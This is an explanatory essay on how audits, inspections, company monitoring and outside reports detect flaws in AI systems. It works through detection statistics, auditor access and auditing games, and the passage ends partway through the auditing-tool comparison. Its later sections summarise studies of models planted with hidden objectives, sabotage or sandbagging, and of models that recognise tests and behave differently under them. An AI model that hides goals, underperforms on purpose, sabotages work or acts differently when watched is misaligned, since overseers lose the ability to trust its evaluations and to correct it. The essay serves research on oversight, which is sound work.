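# Audit, inspection, monitoring and outside observation as ways of detecting AI risks

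## The ways a flaw in an AI system comes to light

There are four main ways people learn that an AI system is dangerous. Independent auditors examine the system or the company behind it, officials use legal powers to inspect the system, the company monitors it in use, and outsiders such as journalists, researchers and users notice problems and report them. Much of the debate is about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and outsiders know few details of how the companies build and test them.

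Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of the paper's nearly fifty contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the auditing it proposes. The paper is still useful for its description of current practice, in which most outside assessors work from public information and products that anyone can use. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of problem they are looking for and how long it can stay hidden.

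### Flaws and incidents

A flaw is a property of a model, its surroundings or its developer that can cause harm, even if it hasn't yet. An incident is an event in which a flaw causes harm or nearly does. For example, a loose wheel nut on a car is a flaw. An incident occurs if the wheel comes off, or if it wobbles and the driver pulls over before it does.

Some flaws lead to incidents almost at once. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter, and users soon got it to post racist messages. Everyone could see the messages, including Microsoft, which withdrew Tay within a day. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Tay as an example of uses that emerge only after release.

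Other flaws go unnoticed for months because nothing has yet triggered them. A model may misbehave only on an unusual request or in a situation its testers never tried. A security hole harms nobody until an intruder finds it. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that predicts financial risk, which a regulator may have to look inside to learn whether its designers allowed for "black swans", events too rare for ordinary experience to give warning of them. On a normal trading day, a program that ignores such events could look just as good as one that accounts for them. Companies can have hidden flaws too. If nobody at a developer has the authority to halt a release, this makes no difference until a release needs to be halted.

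A flaw can also do harm that nobody recognises. American courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. A defendant sees only his own score, so a pattern of errors is visible only to someone who collects many scores and checks what the defendants went on to do. The developer disputed the finding, arguing that the scores were fair by another definition, under which a given score should correspond to the same risk whatever the defendant's race. As Vadlamani and colleagues point out, people who start from different definitions of fairness can reach opposite verdicts on the same data. People therefore sometimes have to settle on a standard before they can call something a flaw.

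The detection delay is the time between when a flaw arises and when someone able to act on it learns of it. The delay can begin long before any incident, and it continues if a user sees a model do something alarming but tells only a friend. It can also begin after release, because companies adjust their models and the software around them, and users change what they ask for, so a new flaw can appear in a system that passed every earlier test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

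### Four detection channels

A detection channel is a way for someone who can act on a flaw to learn of it. The four channels differ as much in who learns the results as in who looks for flaws.

| Channel | Who looks | At what | When | Right of access | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Independent specialists | A model, system or company, measured against stated criteria | At set times, or around a major change | Usually a contract with the company, sometimes a law | The company first; sometimes a regulator or the public |
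| Inspection | Usually officials, sometimes experts whom the company admits | Systems, records, premises and staff | On a schedule, unannounced, or after a complaint | Legal power or agreement | The regulator, or whoever arranged the visit |
| Continuous monitoring | Usually the company that runs the system | Requests, outputs and logs from real use | All the time | The company's control of its own system | Its own staff; outsiders if it chooses or the law requires |
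| Outside observation | Journalists, researchers, users and critics, with help from insiders | Public behaviour, published documents, leaks | Whenever something catches their attention | None beyond what the public has | The public, the company or a regulator |

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of those who built or run it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation. Companies also have internal audit teams, which can catch faults before release. But outsiders rarely see the results, and the paper reports that the public does not regard such teams as credible or independent.

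Inspection is the direct examination, by legal right or by agreement, of systems, records, premises or staff that outsiders cannot normally see. An audit may include an inspection, as when an auditor with a checklist asks to see the server room. An inspector may also arrive without a checklist, wanting only to find out what is going on.

Continuous monitoring is ongoing review, by software or people, of what a system does in use. The company that runs the system usually does this because it has the logs. Outside observation is done by people without privileged access, and it includes what they learn from insiders. An employee who gives documents to a reporter may have been authorized to read them, but the reporter depends on what the employee chose to share.

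No single group sees every flaw. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while researchers and users often come across behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests. People who use a model for a purpose its makers did not foresee are testing it in ways the makers did not think of.

### What there is to examine

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful outputs. Testing the model covers only part of what can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues divide the sources of risk into digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, meaning how the company makes and enforces its decisions. They use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request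 in a test while its weights are stored on a poorly secured server. Or the safety team might find a serious problem but fail to persuade the managers who set the release date.

Developers also use models inside their own companies, and a model that no customer uses can still cause harm. In that case, no member of the public is in a position to notice.

What an examiner can learn depends on their access to the system. Black-box access, which anyone with an account has, is only the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Cohen and colleagues think it can be largely enough for some questions, such as whether a social media platform shows housing or job advertisements in a discriminatory way, if the platform has to cooperate. They would forbid companies to evade, discourage or corrupt such tests. But even a test that the company has not interfered with mainly shows how a system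 responds to the inputs that somebody thought to try. A regulator needs more access to learn how the discrimination comes about and where to intervene.

White-box access lets an examiner retrain a model and inspect its internals, which are the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while handling a request) and the gradients (measures of how a result would change if the weights changed slightly). The examiner can search for abilities or tendencies that do not show in ordinary conversation, or test whether retraining easily removes the model's refusals.

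Outside-the-box access is access to information about how a model was made and used, including training data, code, documents and internal test results. Cohen and colleagues want regulators to have much of this access. They would let agencies see records of models that a company trained but did not release, along with its reasons for preferring one version to another. They also want agencies to see internal messages, the measures the company uses to judge its employees' work, and a description of which teams can overrule which others. If a company says it has no such records or never ran the relevant study, they argue, the agency should be able to order it to produce the information, for instance by running experiments on whether a particular screen design manipulates users.

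The most demanding measure Cohen and colleagues list is full reproducibility. The company would keep copies of the data, code and operating environment that are complete enough for someone to repeat the training or obtain exactly the same outputs. They would reserve this for systems where mistakes could be dire, such as voting machines and power grids, and for companies that have already cheated a government monitor. They concede that it would require a great deal of storage, labour and computing, and might need tools that do not yet exist.

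In practice, access is often partial. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access of a typical third-party auditor, who may see documents and run tests under controlled conditions, as "grey-box". They place regulators between grey and white, and outside researchers and users at black. Brundage and colleagues include differences in access in a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, which grades how much confidence an audit can support. Access also varies in kind. An expert who finds a fault using the weights, without any documents, may never learn that the company's own staff found it a year earlier, while a lawyer with every internal email may be unable to check whether what the engineers wrote about the model was true.

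### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer with limited time has to choose between looking for problems and waiting for others to report them. The standard names for these two approaches come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article in the *American Journal of Political Science* about how the United States Congress oversees the federal agencies that carry out its laws. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agencies' work on its own initiative to look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that allow citizens and interest groups to complain, and it steps in when they do.

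Scholars had noticed that Congress did little patrolling, and some concluded that it neglected its duty. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators rationally preferred alarms, mainly because patrols use up legislators' own time, much of it on agency actions that bother nobody, while under an alarm system other people do the watching. A legislator who deals with a complaint can also take credit with the person who made it. Complaints help with vague laws too, because legislators may not recognise a violation until somebody objects to a particular decision. An alarm system may work even when nobody complains, since an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave, as *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains.

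Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, later turned the idea into a formal model. A legislator can learn about an agency by monitoring it directly, by reading the agency's own reports, or by listening to a knowledgeable third party. Direct monitoring takes a lot of time and effort, which undoes part of the benefit of handing the work to specialists. The agency knows the most but may not want to share what it knows. Listening to third parties takes the legislator little effort, but they have their own interests and may mislead. Lupia and McCubbins count both third parties and the agency's own reports as fire alarms.

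When that classification is applied to AI, a developer that scans its logs day and night is running a patrol from its own point of view. For a regulator who has to wait for the developer to pass on what it found, the same scanning is a fire alarm, and the developer decides whether it goes off.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that the people who raise an alarm are by definition those whom the decision affects, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Listeners have better grounds for belief when the speaker has to sacrifice something to speak up, would be penalized for lying, or is known to want what the listener wants. An engineer who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning meets the first condition, though the sacrifice is stronger evidence that the engineer is sincere than that the engineer is right.

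Some errors may also go unreported because nobody has a motive to complain about them. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits, where applicants protest when an official wrongly refuses them but keep quiet when an official wrongly pays. Similarly, a chatbot user whose harmless question is refused may well post about it, while someone who wanted dangerous instructions and got them has good reason to say nothing. An overseer who relied on complaints alone could therefore hear a lot about excessive caution and little about harmful answers. An overseer who constantly receives alarms about trivial problems may also stop listening.

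All this assumes that the people who suffer harm will notice it in time and be able to complain. In Bawn's discussion, organised groups have the expertise to understand what an agency is proposing, while unorganised ones must spend effort to find out. The gap can be wider with AI. A job applicant rejected by biased software may not know that software was involved. If thieves copy a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital, the patients may never have heard of the developer.

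Even a perfect alarm system responds only after something has started to go wrong. Congress could usually accept that delay, since it can often correct an agency's decision by passing another law. A company can likewise repair a chatbot that gives rude answers, and users lose little by complaining late. But correcting or withdrawing a system afterwards cannot undo some harms, such as deaths or the public release of dangerous weights, whose copies the developer cannot call back. Inspection patrols can begin before anyone is hurt, though they don't guarantee that such harm will be prevented. Inspectors look at samples and can look in the wrong place, and patrols cost money whether or not they find anything. Whether waiting for an alarm is good enough depends on how often each channel catches a flaw, how long it takes, and how much time is left to act.

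## Detection rates, delays and the time left to act

A hypothetical chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous instructions in one of every 100,000. The company doesn't know this yet, but auditors might discover it by testing the model, or users might report it. With these invented figures, one can work out how likely each channel is to catch the behaviour and how long it would take.

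### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose auditors send the model 10,000 prompts that resemble ordinary use. Let p be the probability that one conversation shows the behaviour, here 1 in 100,000. One prompt fails to show it with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them fail to show it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the auditors see the behaviour at least once with probability

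1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An audit that tests 10,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of detecting that a model would give out dangerous instructions about 100 times a day once released.

The same formula shows what auditors can conclude when they find nothing. They can calculate the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications so far. For 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true rate in the example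 and enough to produce 3,000 dangerous answers a day.

If a model shows a behaviour in 1 of every 100,000 responses on average, auditors would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating that rate to within about 10% requires around 10 million samples, enough to produce about 100 cases.

The rule of three applies to one behaviour that the auditors named beforehand. If they look for many kinds of failure at once, at least one of their limits is more likely to be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) argues for methods that allow for this. A crude correction for 100 kinds of failure raises each limit from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

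The rule also needs a value for n, which published results do not always include. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's figure counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted separate tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n, and a "0%" reported without a count puts almost no limit on the true rate.

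Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind by comparing how probable the result is under two hypotheses, for instance that a model fails at a certain rate and that it fails half as often. In the worked example, 10,000 clean prompts are about 95% as likely from a model that fails once in 100,000 conversations as from one that fails once in 200,000, so the auditors learn almost nothing about which model they have. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of the worse hypothesis unless its failure rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For a failure that happens once in 100 conversations, 138 clean prompts are enough.

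Auditors can also search for failures instead of sampling ordinary use. If a skilled team would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, a single unsuccessful attempt cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of what they were. Kaur chose those rates for illustration, and a real team would have to measure its own, perhaps by attacking models it already knows to be dangerous or safe.

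### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. Auditors who get ten thousand harmless answers can therefore learn more than that there were no failures, because some of the prompts may have come closer to producing one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used these near misses to predict failures in much larger samples.

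They first measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and took the ten highest-scoring prompts. For each of the ten, they calculated the fraction of all prompts that scored at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives reason to expect a roughly straight line when the logarithm of that fraction is plotted against the score. Extending the line to a fraction of 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst prompt among 100,000, even if the test used only 1,000.

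To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. Some misses were much larger, and the average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, since they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

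Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

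Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three powers of ten, and they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. In the worked example, going from 10,000 audit prompts to one day's conversations is a step of three powers of ten, and going to a year's conversations is a step of more than five. Real users may also send kinds of prompts that the auditors never tried. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Its forecast of the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models. One possible cause is a rare type of prompt on which a model does much worse. If the small sample contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts.

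Other researchers have tried to detect rare failures with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much testers miss when they take only one answer per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once. After 10,000 tries per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The researchers then altered the activations of several models to make unsafe versions that gave harmful answers more often. To estimate an original model's failure rate, they sampled answers from its unsafe version and took an average, weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. Plain repetition needs 10 to 20 times as many.

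This method requires access to the model's weights and gives a separate rate for each prompt. Rewording a prompt can change the rate greatly. The estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of runaway answers with only black-box access and as few as 200 evaluations. They broke the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long answer, the chance of an extremely long answer is 1 in 100. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and they warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for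 estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

To test a new model in conditions closer to real use, OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write another (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Software then checked the new responses for misbehaviour. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

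Exact rates were harder to predict. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. In that case, Williams and colleagues expected the model to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, and observed it 35.2 times. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

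OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's detection limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so the method might catch the behaviour in the worked example. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The chance is the same as in the audit of 10,000 prompts, because both samples are a tenth of the size at which one failure would be expected.

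### How long a flaw stays undetected

After release, the behaviour in the worked example occurs 100 times a day. If users report one case in 1,000, the first report arrives after an average of 1,000 occurrences, which takes 10 days. There is a 5% chance that the company will have received no report after 30 days.

The reporting rate is the weakest of these assumptions. Drug companies have the same difficulty, because doctors and patients choose whether to report a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance tells companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Some of the chatbot's users wanted the dangerous instructions, so they may not report them. If users reported only one case in a million, the first report would take about 27 years.

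For audits, the delay depends on how often they happen and how good they are. Suppose auditors come every T days and each audit catches the flaw with probability q. The flaw can arise at any point between two audits, so the next one is T/2 days away on average. It takes 1/q audits on average to catch the flaw, which means 1/q − 1 more after the first, each T days after the last. The mean delay is therefore

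T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

A yearly audit with a 60% chance of catching the flaw takes an average of about 426 days to detect it, and the behaviour occurs about 42,600 times in that period. The 60% figure is generous. To reach it, auditors would have to do more than send 10,000 ordinary prompts, perhaps by studying the model's internals or reading the company's test results. With the prompts alone, each audit would have a 9.5% chance of catching the flaw, and the mean delay would be about ten years. Even a yearly audit that always caught the flaw would take an average of half a year to detect it.

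In this example, user reports are therefore much faster than the yearly audit, and they stay faster as long as users report more than about one case in 42,600. Auditors with a 60% catch rate would have to come every eight or nine days to match an average delay of ten days.

The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching a flaw, which is optimistic. Auditors who repeat last year's tests will probably miss what they missed last year. A catch rate of 60% might mean that they find six out of ten kinds of flaw every time and never find the other four, however many audits they carry out.

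The company's own monitoring could be faster than either. Software that recognised only one case in ten would flag the behaviour after about two and a half hours. But staff would have difficulty noticing the flag. If the software also raised a false alarm in one harmless conversation per 1,000, they would receive about 10,000 false alarms a day along with ten real ones.

### When the ranking changes

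A fast channel is useful only if people can still act on the warning. Suppose the instructions enable irreversible harm and a single occurrence is enough. On average, the behaviour will first occur about 14 minutes after release. Users cannot report it before then, so even a perfect reporting system would be too late. Only a warning before release would come in time, so the audit is the better choice in this case, even though it looked slow and unreliable before. Monitoring helps only if the software can block the answer before the user receives it.

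Now suppose the harm is repairable but the behaviour never appears under test conditions. The trigger might be a situation testers did not think of, or the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests are often easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If an audit consists only of tests that never trigger the behaviour, q is zero and the mean delay is infinite, while users notice the behaviour as quickly as before.

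| Way of finding the behaviour | Harm is repairable | One occurrence is irreversible | Behaviour never appears in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test prompts before release | 9.5% chance of finding it | 9.5% chance of a warning in time | No chance |
| Yearly audit with a 60% catch rate | 426 days, 42,600 occurrences | Too late, unless the first audit comes before release | Never, if the auditors rely on tests |
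| User reports | 10 days, 1,000 occurrences | Too late | 10 days, 1,000 occurrences |

If a behaviour never appears in tests and a single occurrence would do irreversible harm, neither test prompts nor user reports can give a warning in time. Someone would have to find evidence of the flaw elsewhere, such as in the model's weights, the training records or what staff know.

### Inspecting before a defect becomes a failure

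Maintenance engineers face a similar problem with machines that wear out between inspections. Many of them use the concept of "delay time", which Christer proposed for buildings in 1976 and applied to industry with Waller in 1984. Wang explains in *Delay Time Modelling* that a machine usually keeps working for a while after an inspection could first reveal a defect. The delay time is the period from then until the machine fails, which is the time available for preventing the failure. It differs from the detection delay, which is the time people take to learn of the defect.

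The delay time depends on who is looking. In Wang's example, a car's exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, since drivers do not normally look under their cars, but a mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If the cause is loose bolts instead, the driver may feel vibration for days or weeks beforehand.

The interval between inspections therefore has to be shorter than the time between a defect becoming detectable and the failure it causes. Suppose that a flaw in an AI system leaves evidence in the company's records for 90 days before it causes harm, and that each inspection during that time has a 60% chance of catching it. A yearly inspection has about a 25% chance of falling within the 90 days, so it prevents the harm about 15% of the time. An inspection every 90 days prevents it 60% of the time. With an inspection every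 30 days, three fall within the period, and the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

Delay times also vary, so inspections spaced at the average delay come too late for many defects. Wang gives the example of a factory where two defects arise each day and take about 33 days on average to cause a breakdown, though some take much less. If inspectors came every 33 days, about 37% of defects would cause a breakdown before the next visit, even if the inspectors never missed anything. With weekly visits, the figure would be about 10%. Wang reports that almost none of the case studies using the method supported the assumption that inspections are perfect. Wang concludes that weekly inspection keeps lost time lowest when each visit finds 70% of the defects present and each visit or breakdown stops work for 30 minutes.

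Some failures give no sign that they have happened. A fire extinguisher can stop working without anyone noticing until there is a fire or somebody tests it. An AI developer's procedure for shutting down a dangerous model can fail unnoticed in the same way.

These cases suggest that inspection is indispensable when a flaw gives no outside sign early enough for anyone to act, and the evidence lies where only an inspector can look. The rusted bracket requires inspection because the driver notices nothing until the exhaust falls off, while a mechanic can see the rust. The loose bolts do not, because the vibration gives the driver time to visit a garage.

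Whether a warning comes too late depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on the harm. A company may be able to switch off a chatbot within minutes, but it may need weeks to retrain a model or replace insecure servers. Where the evidence can be found depends partly on what the developer makes public. If it has published a model's weights, outsiders can search them too, and a flaw that shows up there does not meet the criterion.

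## What auditors can find in a model with different kinds of access

The yearly audit in the worked example had a 60% chance of catching a flaw. Real audits may do better or worse, depending on the flaw, the auditors' tools and how much of the system the company lets them examine.

### The steps of an audit

Auditors begin by turning a general worry into a claim that evidence could contradict, such as a company's claim that its coding assistant doesn't sabotage the work people give it. A bug can be sabotage or an honest mistake, so the auditors have to decide what would count as sabotage. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares two standards. A grading model that looked for any flaw that might be sabotage found some in the work of harmless models too, but when it looked only for clear signals, such as destructive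 actions that no mistake could explain, it found them only in models trained to sabotage.

The access auditors need depends on the claim they are checking. With black-box access, they can show that an AI assistant deletes files during ordinary tasks. To learn whether an assistant that doesn't delete files would start after a customer retrained it, they have to retrain it themselves, which requires white-box access. To learn whether the company already knew about the problem, they need its internal test results.

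The auditors then try to elicit the behaviour by giving the assistant many tasks in which it could appear. Software now does much of this work. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic used auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lists several techniques that go beyond asking questions. An auditor can write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, have it write the user's next message instead of its own, or have it continue a plain text outside any conversation. A model that avoids a subject when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

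If auditors have the weights, they can also examine the model's internals. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features that people can often name, such as criticism of governments. With steering, auditors change the activations while the model is running, perhaps to push it towards honesty, and compare its answers with and without the change.

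When auditors find a problem, they try to trace it to its source. If the assistant adds security holes to programs, its training data may contain many programs with such holes, and the next model trained on that data may have the same fault. Finally, the auditors report the claim they tested, their access and methods, the number of trials and how confident they are. Readers need these details because a finding of no sabotage could come from an afternoon of chatting with the model or a month of work with its weights.

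### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the standard case for giving auditors more access. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly had black-box access. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so these auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can prove a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can prove there is none unless they make further assumptions. The rule of three, for example, assumes that the test prompts resemble ordinary use, so it can't rule out a failure on the worst prompt a determined user might find.

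White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. They can use gradients to work out how to alter an input to bring the model closer to a failure. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching this way on models with public weights, then trying the results on the closed models. Auditors can also retrain a model, sometimes on a small number of examples, to bring out harmful abilities that the developer's safety training had only suppressed.

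Auditors can also use a model's internals to find evidence that it doesn't behave in a certain way. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and compare them. With access to the activations, the auditor can test whether any classifier can predict the user's politics from them. If none can, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is only as good as the classifiers the auditor tries, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

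Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to examine and work out why a problem arose. If auditors learn that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples, they know which social biases to test for. If they can read the company's own test results, they can spend their time on what the company left out and see how it responded to what it found. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and material related to child abuse that others had overlooked.

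Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, replied in the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is a job for whoever repairs the system. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only those that can be fixed. She uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated real people, so she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind how it reasons internally.

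O'Neil is right about outcomes that have already happened often enough to measure. If a hiring program rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men, its past decisions can show it, and its weights would add little. But auditors get these records from the company, sometimes because a regulator insists, so her audits rely on a form of outside-the-box access as well as on the system's outputs.

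Casper and colleagues are right about questions that historical data cannot answer. A new model has no history, and people may not yet have asked an existing one for help with a weapon or retrained a stolen copy of it. O'Neil's approach also assumes that a system that keeps passing the tests will treat the next person the same way. That assumption is reasonable for a program that scores job applications by a fixed formula, but less so for a model that can tell a test from real use.

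### Games with planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which is rarely known in a real audit.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed. The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only one model and four teams. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered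 more, because the successful teams had both.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game about "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. A model that sandbagged on a test of hacking skills could look safe enough to release. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had to identify them.

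In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, question the models and use probes, but could not retrain anything. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from coin tosses. They gave each of the three harmless models a more than 90% chance of sandbagging. They wrote that they were confident only one model should be deployed, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but they also reacted to harmless oddities, so the team did not rely on them.

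In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. One sandbagger had earlier won their trust, but when they trained it on a single correct answer, its scores rose so sharply that they recognised it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one harmless model. But they became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had earlier identified correctly, and finished with two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same retraining would probably have caught that model too, but the team had run out of time to try it on the relevant test.

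Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Retraining also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so a higher score does not prove that a model was hiding anything. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model's abilities are may not need that proof, since the scores after retraining measure those abilities. Training on answers from a different test did not work, so the auditor needs correct answers of the right kind. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to correct than these. They also warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

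Treutlein and colleagues tested an easier case. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who normally helps audit Anthropic's new models then had two hours to study the results, and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

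The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading records does not always work this well. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), machine-learning researchers working alone had about 90 minutes with the complete record of an experiment. They knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage and still had trouble finding it.

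### Which tools work

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, so human games produce few results. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an agent. They made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours with four different training methods. The behaviours include flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the planted behaviour. The agent, a small Claude model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the behaviour after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

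| Tools given to the agent, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of about 50 conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having it write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having it continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

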